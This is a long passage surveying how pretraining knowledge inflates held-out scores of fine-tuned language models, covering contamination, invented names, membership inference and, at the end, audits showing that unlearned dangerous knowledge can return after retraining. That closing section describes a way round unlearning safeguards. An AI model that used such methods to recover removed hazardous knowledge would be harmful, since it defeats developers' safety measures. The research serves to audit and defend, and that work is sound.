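Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that a model can need very little fine-tuning before it can use knowledge stored in pretraining. A small fine-tuning dataset therefore doesn't necessarily limit the problem.

Researchers invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as who is whose mother. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, to memorise pairs of names with a meaningless symbol between them. For instance, the model learned to follow "Gene Finley" and the symbol with "Cody Ross", but nothing in the training text indicated that Cody Ross was Gene Finley's mother. After 20 passes through the training text, the model correctly answered only 36% of ordinary questions about the facts.

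The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 50 facts per relation, using one ordinary wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" After a single pass, average accuracy across ten other wordings was 76%. For facts left out of this second stage, the model's probability for the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.79 in the training wording. The other seven models they tried, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially.

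For facts about who wrote which book, the model was fine-tuned on one fact in one wording. After eight passes over it, the model answered every question in the same wording and 76% of questions in other wordings. It could do this because the memorised pairs already had a consistent structure, and fine-tuning only had to connect the meaningless symbol with the idea of authorship. When the researchers left out the symbol and had the model memorise the bare pairs, it didn't generalise.

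As with the biographies, the result depended on how well the model had stored the facts. Fine-tuning on 50 author facts gave 38% accuracy in the training wording when the model had first been trained on the memorisation data for three passes, and 100% when it had been trained for 20. A researcher who saw only the fine-tuning stage would think the same training had worked badly on one model and perfectly on the other.

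A model can learn how to retrieve a fact from training on other facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) reversed the usual order by teaching the form of the request before the facts. One copy of a small model learned 1,000 invented capitals as plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same capitals in five forms, including questions and instructions. Both then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements.

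The two copies completed those statements almost equally well. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements got 0.0% of the new capitals right, and the one trained on five forms got 97.7%. Neither had seen this exact form in training. Jang and colleagues raised the failing copy's accuracy on the list form from zero to 92% without further training, by adding a fixed vector to its activations just before the answer, so the copy already contained the facts.

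They also repeated the first stage with wrong answers, pairing every country with another country's capital. The model still got 64% of the new capitals right in the list form. With facts about currencies instead of capitals, it got 90%. The model can't have learned anything true about capitals from the wrong answers, so only a way of responding to a request carried over to the new countries.

Performance depended on fairly small details of the request, which complicates the simple picture of fine-tuning as teaching a format. It improved only to 17% and 23% on two forms of the request that shared no pair of consecutive word pieces with the earlier training. A model can therefore score low on held-out questions because their wording is unfamiliar, even if it has stored every answer.

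### Known and unknown facts about real entities

Invented facts make the mechanism easy to see, but researchers usually test on real ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S to answer from memory questions about real people, places and works, such as "Where was [entity] educated?"

They report removing training records until no subject or answer overlapped with the test set. This removed only 2.1% of the records, and some questions ask which country a place is in, so common answers such as countries may well have remained in both sets. If the held-out score measured only what the model learned from the fine-tuning records, the base model's knowledge of the test entities should have little effect on it.

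The base model was tested on each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, the test recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as highly known if the most likely answer was right every time, and maybe known if it was right only some of the time. It counted as weakly known if only random samples were ever right, and unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

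They then fine-tuned the model on facts from one category at a time, and on a natural mix. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on held-out facts, with training stopped at the best validation performance.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All held-out facts | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
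| Maybe known | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

Results vary far more between columns than between rows. Whatever facts the model trained on, it correctly answered at least 95% of questions about highly known facts and hardly any about unknown ones. Even when every training fact was unknown to the model, it learned enough about the task to retrieve what it already knew.

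The earlier formula for familiar and new entities also works for known and unknown facts. Let $\kappa$ be the share of test facts that the base model knows to some degree, $\rho$ the fine-tuned model's accuracy on those, and $g$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$A = \kappa\rho + (1-\kappa)g.$$

In Gekhman and colleagues' test set, $\kappa$ was 0.67. For the model fine-tuned on the natural mix, $\rho$ works out at 0.64 and $g$ at 0.018, which gives the overall accuracy of 43.5%. Almost 99% of its right answers were therefore about facts that the base model had got right at least once. An entity-level split does not determine $\kappa$, $\rho$ or $g$. If 90% of the test facts had been known, with the same balance between the three known categories, the same model would have scored about 58%.

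Fine-tuning does affect $\rho$, sometimes in the wrong direction. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, it had memorised few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. When training continued for 50 passes, until the model had memorised all the training answers, the accuracy of the version trained on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on highly known facts. The researchers think it had learned to produce answers with no basis in what it knew. They found a similar pattern on seven relations absent from the fine-tuning data.

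A fall in the held-out score can be a side effect of memorisation during fine-tuning. As the model memorises facts about new entities, it becomes worse at retrieving facts about others. A researcher might conclude that the model failed to generalise when it had actually lost access to facts it could retrieve before fine-tuning.

The experiment used one model, but *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) reports a similar gap with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama scored 40.3% on questions from the same source after fine-tuning on known facts and 28.3% after fine-tuning on unknown ones. When the researchers changed the prompt at test time, for example by adding worked examples, the scores rose to 43.5% and 41.6%, which reduced the gap from 12 points to about two without more training. Most of the gap must have come from how well the models used their knowledge, because a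 few examples about other entities can't supply thousands of missing facts.

### Contamination that fine-tuning brings back

Pretraining data can also contain the test records themselves. A researcher might hope to rule out any effect of this leak by testing the base model before fine-tuning. If it does no better than a model pretrained without those records, the leak seems harmless.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* that this can be misleading. They further pretrained four open models, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens each. To make a contaminated version of each model, they inserted five copies of the GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks) test sets near the beginning of the training data.

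Soon after training on the test questions, the contaminated models scored higher than the uncontaminated ones, but this lead shrank to almost nothing as pretraining continued on clean text. The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' ordinary training questions, which contained no leaked material, and the lead returned. The renewed lead was more than two percentage points in almost every comparison and reached about four.

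Those differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so two points is only about one standard error when accuracy is near 50%, and the reported intervals don't include variation between training runs. The result is still fairly convincing because it is consistent across models.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions, increased the contaminated models' lead only on the leaked tests. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to each question and learns from their scores. It increased the lead on the leaked tests and, to a smaller extent, on two tests that had not leaked. With larger models, supervised fine-tuning made the inflation more specific to the leaked test, while GRPO spread the benefit more widely.

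Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the models learned something more general from the leaked questions during reinforcement learning. That may be right, but one of the two clean tests, GSMPlus, consists of altered GSM8K problems, so a model that remembered the originals might have an advantage on it. The other, HumanEval, is better evidence because it is a separate set of programming tasks. How this works in models much larger than 4 billion parameters is still unknown.

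Reinforcement learning can also improve ordinary factual recall. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4%, whereas supervised fine-tuning left it at 29.5%. Reinforcement learning didn't help on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 5% right before fine-tuning. One would expect this if reinforcement learning mostly made stored facts easier to retrieve and the model had stored few of the SimpleQA answers.

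The same can happen with whole passages of text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on one author's books greatly increased their verbatim recall of other authors' books, while fine-tuning on synthetic stories barely increased it.

In all these cases, a test of the base model before fine-tuning underestimates what it has stored. If a researcher subtracts the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's, the difference still includes anything that fine-tuning made accessible. (People who audit unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model, face the same difficulty.)

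### Is retrieval a kind of generalisation?

One could argue that the model has still generalised, even though its answers came from pretraining. It was fine-tuned on questions about some people and then answered questions about others, which is what the researcher wanted it to do.

Fine-tuning a model to answer questions about some people doesn't guarantee that it can retrieve what it learned about others in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models memorised the answers for half of the people and still couldn't answer questions about the rest. A model that succeeds has learned a procedure that works for names outside the fine-tuning data. The choice of training facts also makes some difference. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on maybe-known facts was 60% after training on highly known facts and 70% after training on other maybe-known ones. A company that wants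 to give its customers access to what a model learned in pretraining needs the model to generalise to new names in this way.

So the model has learned a way of retrieving facts on one set of names and applied it to another. It hasn't learned new facts about the held-out people or how to work them out. The procedure only works on people the model has stored something about, which is why accuracy on unknown facts stayed at or below 3.2% in all of Gekhman and colleagues' single-category and mixed runs. The procedure can also produce false answers. Wu and colleagues took pairs of names that a model had memorised as mothers and children and fine-tuned it on the false claim, for 50 of the pairs, that one person was abusing the other. The model extended the claim to the remaining 50 pairs. On an entity-level split, these answers would look like excellent generalisation even though all of them are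 false.

In a harder case, the answer itself is new. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took existing relations, such as the continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. All European places might get "crab" and all Asian ones "zebra". They fine-tuned models on the labels of some places, without mentioning continents, and tested them on others. For example, a model trained to label Paris "crab" might be tested on Munich.

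No pretraining text pairs Munich with "crab" in this sense, so the model can't be reciting the answer. Yet the models did very well on some relations. Across 70 relations and 11 models, success correlated strongly with how easily a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The correlation within each model was between 0.87 and 0.92. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the entities were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training entities.

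This is more than retrieval, because the model had to learn that the labels followed continents. But it had already learned in pretraining to distinguish continents and to place Munich in one of them. Fine-tuning added a handful of links between continents and animals. The model would presumably do no better than chance on an invented city with no description, since it would have no continent to use.

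Knowledge from pretraining can affect a test even when the labels are new. Suppose a researcher has experts rate companies as "sound" or "fragile", fine-tunes a model to predict the ratings from financial accounts, and holds out a third of the companies. The ratings are unpublished, so they can't be in the pretraining data. But if the held-out companies include Enron, the model may know that it collapsed in 2001. If the model has also learned that failed companies tend to be rated "fragile", it could get Enron right without using the accounts. Replacing the company's name with an invented string would remove the most direct route to that knowledge, although distinctive figures in the accounts might still identify the company.

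Whether this is a problem depends on the intended use, as it does with entities shared between training and test data. If the model will rate companies founded next year, it will have no information about them from pretraining, so its score on the held-out companies could be far too optimistic.

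## How to detect and reduce pretraining exposure

A researcher can deal with a model that may already know about Enron in two ways. The first is to change the test so that this knowledge doesn't help, by inventing companies, choosing companies too new to appear in the pretraining data, or hiding the names of real ones. The second is to keep the real companies and try to find out how much the model already knew about them. Most of these methods only require running the model, but some require access to its pretraining data or control over its training.

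### Invented names

In the 1950s the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and asked them to finish "There are two ...". The children had never heard the word, so they had to use a rule to produce "wugs". Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that the same test with a slug would not show that a child knew the rule, because the child might remember hearing "slugs". They argue that researchers were making this mistake with pretrained language models.

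Their example was COGS, a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. Some words occur only once in its training data, in a single grammatical role. "Hedgehog" appears there as a subject and in the test as an object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". A model trained only on COGS has to work out the new use from other nouns. But T5, the pretrained model that Kim and colleagues studied, had already trained on about a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly included "hedgehog" many times in both roles.

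They replaced these words in two ways. The first used letter strings such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw", which they confirmed were absent from T5's pretraining text. T5 breaks such strings into word pieces that it already has vectors for. The second added a new token to the vocabulary for each word, with a vector that had not been trained during pretraining. They then fine-tuned T5 on the altered data. Test accuracy fell from 83% to 64–69% with letter strings, and to 32% or less with new tokens.

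Kim and colleagues call the difference overestimation caused by earlier exposure. But the difference could also arise because strange words are harder to handle, so they also built a test set in which each controlled word keeps its role from training and only the word itself is unusual. The table compares accuracy on that set with accuracy on the new roles, leaving out the part of COGS that tests new sentence structures.

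| Controlled words | Familiar role (%) | New role (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Letter strings, four kinds | 69.9–78.3 | 74.0–79.8 |
| New tokens, random starting vectors | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| New tokens, average of existing vectors | 37.9 | 7.0 |

T5 did no worse with letter strings in the new role than in the familiar one. So the drop from 83% seems to come from the difficulty of unfamiliar words in general, not from losing the memory of hedgehogs as objects. This conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

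New tokens did cause a further drop in the new role, but exposure can't explain that either. When Kim and colleagues trained a smaller T5 on COGS with no pretraining at all, it scored 75% with new tokens. The fully pretrained version scored 28%. A model without pretraining has no earlier exposure to lose, so removing exposure should at worst have brought the pretrained model down to the same level. The two replacements differ only in how the model represents the words. A plausible explanation is that pretraining tunes the network to vectors of a certain kind, that letter strings are made of such vectors, and that a single training example isn't enough to give a new token a suitable one. (The model could produce the new tokens. About 97% of its answers for the new roles contained one, but the answers were still usually wrong.)

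Made-up names spelled in ordinary letters are therefore the better choice for testing a model on new people or companies, which is also how new names appear in real use.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the letter-string experiment on COGS and extended it to the GeoQuery and SCAN datasets. The accuracy of the pretrained models, T5 and BART, dropped sharply, while that of models trained from scratch did not, so the strings aren't inherently harder. But "hedgehog" and "bahufowu" are equally new to a model trained from scratch, so this comparison can't separate the effect of earlier exposure to a particular use of a word from the effect of having a good representation of the word. The replacement also changed the models' ranking, with a rank correlation between the original and altered versions of 0.23 to 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order.

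T5 and BART are outdated, so we can infer little about current models from these percentages. The control is still worth copying. If a model can find an invented person's university in a one-sentence text but not in a long one, the unfamiliar name is probably not the problem.

Invented names need no special access to the model, but they only suit tasks in which the record includes the answer or the facts needed to derive it. The alternative is to train the model on the facts first, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with synthetic biographies. An invented name can still suggest a nationality, as Petrov suggests Russian. Once the test is online, later models may be trained on it, so it is safer to publish the program that generates the names and make new ones for each evaluation.

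### Entities newer than the training data

Pretraining data that ends in December 2025 can't contain an article about a company founded in March 2026. A test on companies founded after the cutoff uses real names, texts and facts. The researcher only needs to know the model's cutoff date and switch off web search if the model has it.

A model may have seen text from after its stated pretraining cutoff, because the developer may have used newer text in later training. New entities are also rarely entirely new. A new company's founders may have had long public careers, newspapers write about films years before their release, and this year's phone has most of the features of last year's. It helps to search for the earliest mention of each entity rather than rely on its official start date.

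Recent entities may also be harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. Young companies are small, and their accounts are short and odd. If accuracy is 80% on old companies and 65% on new ones, some of the 15-point gap could come from this added difficulty. Testing a second model with a later cutoff helps separate the two explanations. If it does equally well on both groups, the new companies probably aren't harder in themselves. A sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the first model's cutoff would also be good evidence of exposure, but the decline may be gradual. People keep writing about a company for years after its founding, so the pretraining data contains less about companies founded just before the cutoff.

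These tests also expire. Every new base model comes with a later cutoff, and last year's unseen companies become familiar ones.

### Hiding or swapping names

When the records contain long texts, such as company accounts, the researcher can keep the texts but replace names like "Enron" with "Company A" or an invented name. This requires access only to the test data.

The rest of the text may still reveal the company, so good masking has to cover subsidiaries, executives, products and addresses, and perhaps round the figures. A simple check is to ask the model to name the company, as in *IRC-Bench*. But a wrong guess doesn't prove that masking has worked. The results of Nishida and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on facts about an entity even if it fails to connect the entity's names.

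Thorough masking creates the opposite problem, because it also removes legitimate evidence that an analyst would want, such as the industry and the exact figures. If accuracy falls after masking, the model may have lost the cues that let it recall the company, or it may have lost information it was supposed to use. Small, recent companies can serve as a control, since the model has little to recall about them. If masking lowers accuracy by 2 points on those companies and by 10 points on famous ones, recognition probably explains about 8 of the 10 points, provided that the two groups' financial accounts are otherwise similar.

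Swapping names gives a more direct measure. Let $f(n,x)$ be the probability of a "fragile" rating that the model gives to accounts $x$ under the name $n$. For the accounts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of many different companies, the effect of the name is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(\text{Enron},x_i)-f(\text{Company A},x_i)\bigr].$$

If the model rates other companies' accounts as much more fragile when they carry Enron's name, the name alone is raising the ratings. Little or no change is less informative, because the accounts may contradict what the model learned about Enron so plainly that the name has no effect, even if it would affect the ratings of Enron's real accounts. Swapping names is therefore better for detecting exposure than for removing it. Researchers who want to remove it should use invented names, because another real name brings in what the model learned about that company.

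### Searching open pretraining data

For a few models, the developer has published the pretraining data, and the researcher can look up what it contains. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, did this for nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They took questions from Natural Questions and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and sorted them by whether the answer occurs in the collection:

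1. A keyword search finds the 100 documents that best match the question.
2. A program checks whether any of them contains the answer as a string.
3. A language model reads the text around each match and decides whether it really answers the question.

The third step matters because many matches are coincidences. For example, "Rihanna" is the expected answer to a question about the subject of a Justin Bieber song, but the search found her name in a sentence about Icelandic musicians. This step lowered the share of questions with an answer in the collection from 73.9% to 66.2% for Natural Questions and from 78.9% to 70.9% for SQuAD.

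To check the sorting, Gu and colleagues asked a 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model the questions without any supporting text. It answered 19.6% of the supported Natural Questions correctly but only 0.8% of the unsupported ones. For SQuAD, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. This suggests that the method misses few of the facts the model can recall. But the check isn't fully independent, because the search and the scoring rely on the same answer strings. If the official answer is worded unusually, the search won't find it in the collection, and the scoring will also reject a correct answer in ordinary words.

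NanoKnow searches for answers, but checking an entity-level split means searching for entities, which is harder. "Buffalo" may mean a city, an American football team or an animal, and an article about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the mentions of entities throughout the English Wikipedia with Wikidata identifiers, using Wikipedia's own links, software that matches names to entities, and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. They then trained 12 models on the labelled text, so researchers can look up which entities had appeared in each model's training data by any point in training.

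In a comparison on 1,000 entities, LMEnt found more correct passages than name search for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the type of name search. Adding each entity's known aliases made name search worse. As the researchers retrieved more passages, the share that were correct fell to 27% for a name search that included aliases and ignored capitalization, but stayed above 97% for LMEnt.

When test entities must be absent from the pretraining data, a false match does less harm than a missed mention, because it only removes a usable entity from the test, while a missed mention can leave in an entity that the model was trained on. An alias search that returns many false matches can therefore still be useful if enough entities remain.

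Gottesman and colleagues took five days to label 3.6 billion tokens on eight H100 processors. Current pretraining collections often exceed 10 trillion tokens, which would take the same processors about 38 years. Searching for just the test entities and running the labelling software on the results would take far less computation. The larger obstacle is that most developers don't publish their data, so a researcher who uses a closed model can at best repeat the experiment on an open one.

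### Reworded test items

A search for entities or answers can also miss leaked test records, which developers usually look for by matching text. One filter used for GPT-3, for example, searches for runs of 13 words that occur in both the training data and a test item. It would not match "Where did Alan Turing take his doctorate?" with "Name the university that gave the codebreaker Turing his PhD", because the two share hardly any words.

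Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such items semantic duplicates. A training item counts as one if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They searched for duplicates of programming problems in a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, and in all of its later training data. They converted every text into a vector, found the texts closest to each problem, and used a language model to judge whether those texts were duplicates.

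Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every problem in the MBPP benchmark and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. They then tested the text-matching filters that several developers have described, along with some standard alternatives, on these duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5%. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

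They then tested how such duplicates affect benchmark scores. They divided MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into two halves of 125 problems and generated four semantic duplicates of each problem in the first half. They replaced 500 of the 10,000 examples in a fine-tuning set with these duplicates. After ten passes, models fine-tuned on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *second* half of the benchmark than models fine-tuned on the clean set. This held for Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

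The second half had no duplicates in the training data, so the models must have learned something about MuSR problems in general. The same could happen with an entity-level split, and choosing unfamiliar entities doesn't prevent it. If the pretraining data contains reworded questions from the same benchmark about other people, a model may do better on the held-out people even if they never appear in that data.

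The size of the effect is uncertain. For Olmo 3, the two versions performed equally well after five passes, and the later gap opened partly because the clean version got worse. The experiment used an estimate for MBPP to set the number of duplicates per problem, since Olmo's data contains no natural duplicates of MuSR. It also put the duplicates in the fine-tuning data. In pretraining, they might have less effect, or one that fades and returns, as in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment with leaked test questions.

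Spiesberger and colleagues call the generalisation shallow because training on duplicates mostly didn't improve scores on related benchmarks. This is the weakest part of their argument. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it with or without duplicates, and Qwen3 improved slightly with them. For MBPP, duplicates raised accuracy on the related benchmark from 55% to 67%.

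More convincingly, training on the texts most similar to MuSR problems, but not duplicates of them, barely changed the score, so a shared topic isn't enough to produce the gain. If the training data is open, searching it by meaning will find many duplicates that text matching misses, although the language model that judged the pairs also missed some. If it isn't, the best protection is to write new questions in a new format.

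### Testing without the supporting text

If each record contains a text and a question about it, a much easier check, which works on any model, is to ask the question without the text. A correct answer must then come from what the model learned in training, a shortcut, or luck.

This check is best run on both the base model and the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can make stored facts accessible that the base model fails to recall. The text should be left out, not replaced with an irrelevant one, which would make the check slightly underestimate what the model can recall. When Gu and colleagues gave a nanochat model an irrelevant passage with each question, its accuracy on supported Natural Questions fell from 22.6% to 19.4%, as judged by another language model.

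The next step is to drop every question that the model can answer without the text. This removes the clearest cases of exposure, but others may remain, because a model may know too little to produce an answer and still enough to recognise the right one in a passage. NanoKnow offers some evidence of this. Given the original SQuAD passages, which all contained the answer, the same 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 67.2% of supported questions and 55.4% of unsupported ones.

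That 12-point gap probably overstates the benefit of exposure, because the scoring accepted only answers that contain the official wording. When a language model judged the answers instead, the scores were 73.6% and 68.8%, a gap of about 5 points. Some of the larger gap may therefore come from official answers with awkward wording, which are harder both to find in a collection and to reproduce. Unsupported questions may also be harder in other ways. But the larger nanochat models all showed the gap with both kinds of scoring, so providing the text reduces the influence of earlier knowledge but doesn't seem to eliminate it.

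### Grouping entities by popularity

A researcher without access to the pretraining data can estimate exposure from how well known an entity is, usually measured by views of its Wikipedia page. If the fine-tuned model does much better on well-known entities than on obscure ones, exposure is a likely reason. If the scores are similar, exposure probably has little effect.

LMEnt makes it possible to check this measure against actual exposure. Its models answered questions from PopQA, a dataset about entities of varying popularity. The best model got 7.4% of all questions right, but 66% of those about popular entities. Accuracy tracked page views, but it more closely tracked the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, which makes sense because few people may have written about a famous person's doctorate. For facts with fewer than 100 such passages, larger models did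 hardly better than small ones.

A researcher who can't count passages in a model's pretraining data could count them in Wikipedia instead. Gottesman and colleagues found that their Wikipedia counts also tracked the accuracy of models trained on much more than Wikipedia.

Higher accuracy on famous people may simply mean that questions about them are easier. Repeating the comparison with masked names would help, because if the advantage disappears when the model can't recognise the people, exposure explains it better than easier questions do. Comparing results with and without the supporting text also helps. In NanoKnow, accuracy without the text more than doubled between questions with 1 to 5 supporting documents and those with more than 50, except in the smallest models. With the text, accuracy generally rose more slowly. If a fine-tuned model uses the text, its accuracy should likewise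 depend less on popularity when the text is provided.

Restricting the test to people with few page views will reduce exposure, but the model may still have seen them in pretraining, and a single web page may have been enough for a large model to learn something about them.

### Telling from a model's outputs

Membership inference methods try to determine from a model itself whether something was in its training data. Two recent papers apply them to entities and reach very different results. Both report AUC (called AUROC earlier) for distinguishing items in the training data from items outside it, where guessing gives 0.5.

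Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, ask whether a specific value, such as a name or phone number, filled a given slot in a training sentence. They continued training the open Pythia models on sentences with personal details, then compared each sentence with a copy that swapped one detail for another value of the same type. After one pass through the data, four existing methods told the two apart with AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.54.

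Their own method looks at how much the model prefers the candidate value to similar ones. For a candidate $e$, a sentence $S$ with the slot left empty, and $N$ alternative values $e'_1,\dots,e'_N$, it calculates

$$\log P(e\mid S)-\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(e'_i\mid S)\right).$$

This corrects for sentences in which any name would be likely. The best version, which scores the words after the slot, reached 0.64. It needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

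Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test for pretraining exposure using only the model's answers. They give the model a person's name and 20 related names as clues, and ask who the person is. They repeat the question with the clues in a different order, with some of them missing, or with more randomness in the answers. They then measure how similar the answers are, because the answers should agree if the model knows the person. The AUC was up to 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organisations on OpenLLaMA-7B, and up to 0.94 for people on Qwen2.5-72B.

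The two papers address different questions. The people in Zhu and Yang's study are the subjects of Wikipedia articles, and the training data may mention them in many other places too. After one pass through Satvaty and colleagues' data, the model has seen the value in that sentence once. Detection depends heavily on the number of repetitions, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. They used a model with 8 billion parameters whose training data included test questions copied a known number of times. Common detection methods had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.56 for questions that occurred once, and 0.97 or higher for questions with 64 or more copies.

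The comparison groups also differ, which casts some doubt on the 0.97. Satvaty and colleagues' two sentences are identical apart from one value. Zhu and Yang created their unseen people by combining halves of two real names, and took each clue from a different, randomly chosen Wikipedia page. For each real person, all the clues came from that person's own page. If the clues include the Buffalo Bills, the Wyoming Cowboys and the NFL draft, a model can keep answering "an American football player" even if the person never appeared in its training data. With 20 unrelated clues, its answers will vary. One of Qwen's responses described a list as "a random assortment of names and dates".

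So the method may partly detect whether the clues belong together. Its accuracy improved as the number of clues increased to 20, which would fit this explanation as well as Zhu and Yang's, that more clues help the model recall what it memorized. A fairer test would use real people who became known after the cutoff, with clues from their own pages. Until someone runs that test, 0.97 is better treated as an upper limit than as the expected accuracy on a list of real candidates.

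Even taken at face value, the method isn't accurate enough to certify that a particular person is new to a model. In one of Zhu and Yang's best settings, it correctly flags 92.5% of familiar people and wrongly flags 10% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a researcher applies it to 1,000 candidates, 950 of them familiar to the model. It would pass about 71 of the familiar people as new, along with 45 of the 50 who are new. About 61% of the resulting "unseen" test set would be people already familiar to the model.

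### Planting known examples in training

A developer who controls the training can do better by inserting some test questions into the training data a known number of times, as Wei and colleagues propose. Because the developer knows which questions were inserted, they can measure how strongly a detection method responds to real exposure. As few as ten inserted questions were enough to turn a method's raw scores into usable probabilities.

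The developer can then correct the test score. For question $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, let $p_i$ be the estimated probability that the question was in the training data, and let $q_i$ be the estimated probability that the model would have got it right anyway. The corrected accuracy on $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[p_i q_i+(1-p_i)y_i\bigr].$$

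A correct answer to a question with $p_i=0.8$ and $q_i=0.3$ counts as 0.44 instead of 1. Dropping the suspicious questions gives the wrong result if the leaked questions were harder or easier than the rest, though it is easier than this correction. The correction can also be wrong if $q_i$ is poorly estimated. Estimating $q_i$ well requires another source, such as another model's answers, and far more data than estimating $p_i$ does.

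Methods that deal with leaked test questions don't address ordinary articles about the entities in those questions. To study the effect of such articles, a developer could plant articles about invented people in the pretraining data, some once and some a hundred times, and keep all of these people out of the fine-tuning data. The held-out score for each group would show how much pretraining exposure adds at each level. Hardly anyone outside a company that trains large models could afford to do this at full scale.

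## How to fit the split to the claim: four cases from safety research

When a model rates Enron from its financial accounts, what it learned about Enron in pretraining interferes with the test. Other tests depend on such knowledge. *IRC-Bench*, for example, tests whether a model can name an entity from a description, which it could hardly do for an entity it had never encountered. Whether to remove this knowledge, measure it or leave it alone depends on the claim, as does what to hold out. In four cases from AI safety research, a split by entity ranges from the right tool, to a partial one, to nearly irrelevant.

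### Audits of unlearning

Developers may use unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. Afterwards the model usually stops answering questions on the subject, but the knowledge may only be hidden, and an attacker might be able to recover it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test for hidden knowledge as follows:

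1. Collect facts that the model knows, chosen so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining data contains no information about the held-out facts, so if the model starts answering questions about them correctly again, the answers must have stayed in its weights. Retraining only undid whatever kept the model from using them. Fine-tuning on other scientists can also lead a model to use a fact it had already stored about Turing. This effect spoils a test of generalisation, but here the researchers want to measure it.

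Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the test. The facts from pretraining were the years of historical events, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and questions about dangerous knowledge from a benchmark called WMDP. The researchers tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model away from the facts while preserving its performance on other text, a second method trains it on wrong answers, and RMU disturbs its activations when the forbidden subject comes up. They measured success on the held-out facts by

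$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because the questions had four options and a guess is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of the model's lead over guessing had returned.

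The result was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people, then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was still high with RMU, but with the other two methods it was below 35%, a rate that could be close to guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes that are easy to reverse, although they tried only one dataset of this kind.

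Invented entities rule out pretraining exposure and guarantee that the facts are independent, but they can give the wrong result here. An audit that used only invented people would have made two of the methods look much better than they are on knowledge from pretraining, which developers usually want to remove.

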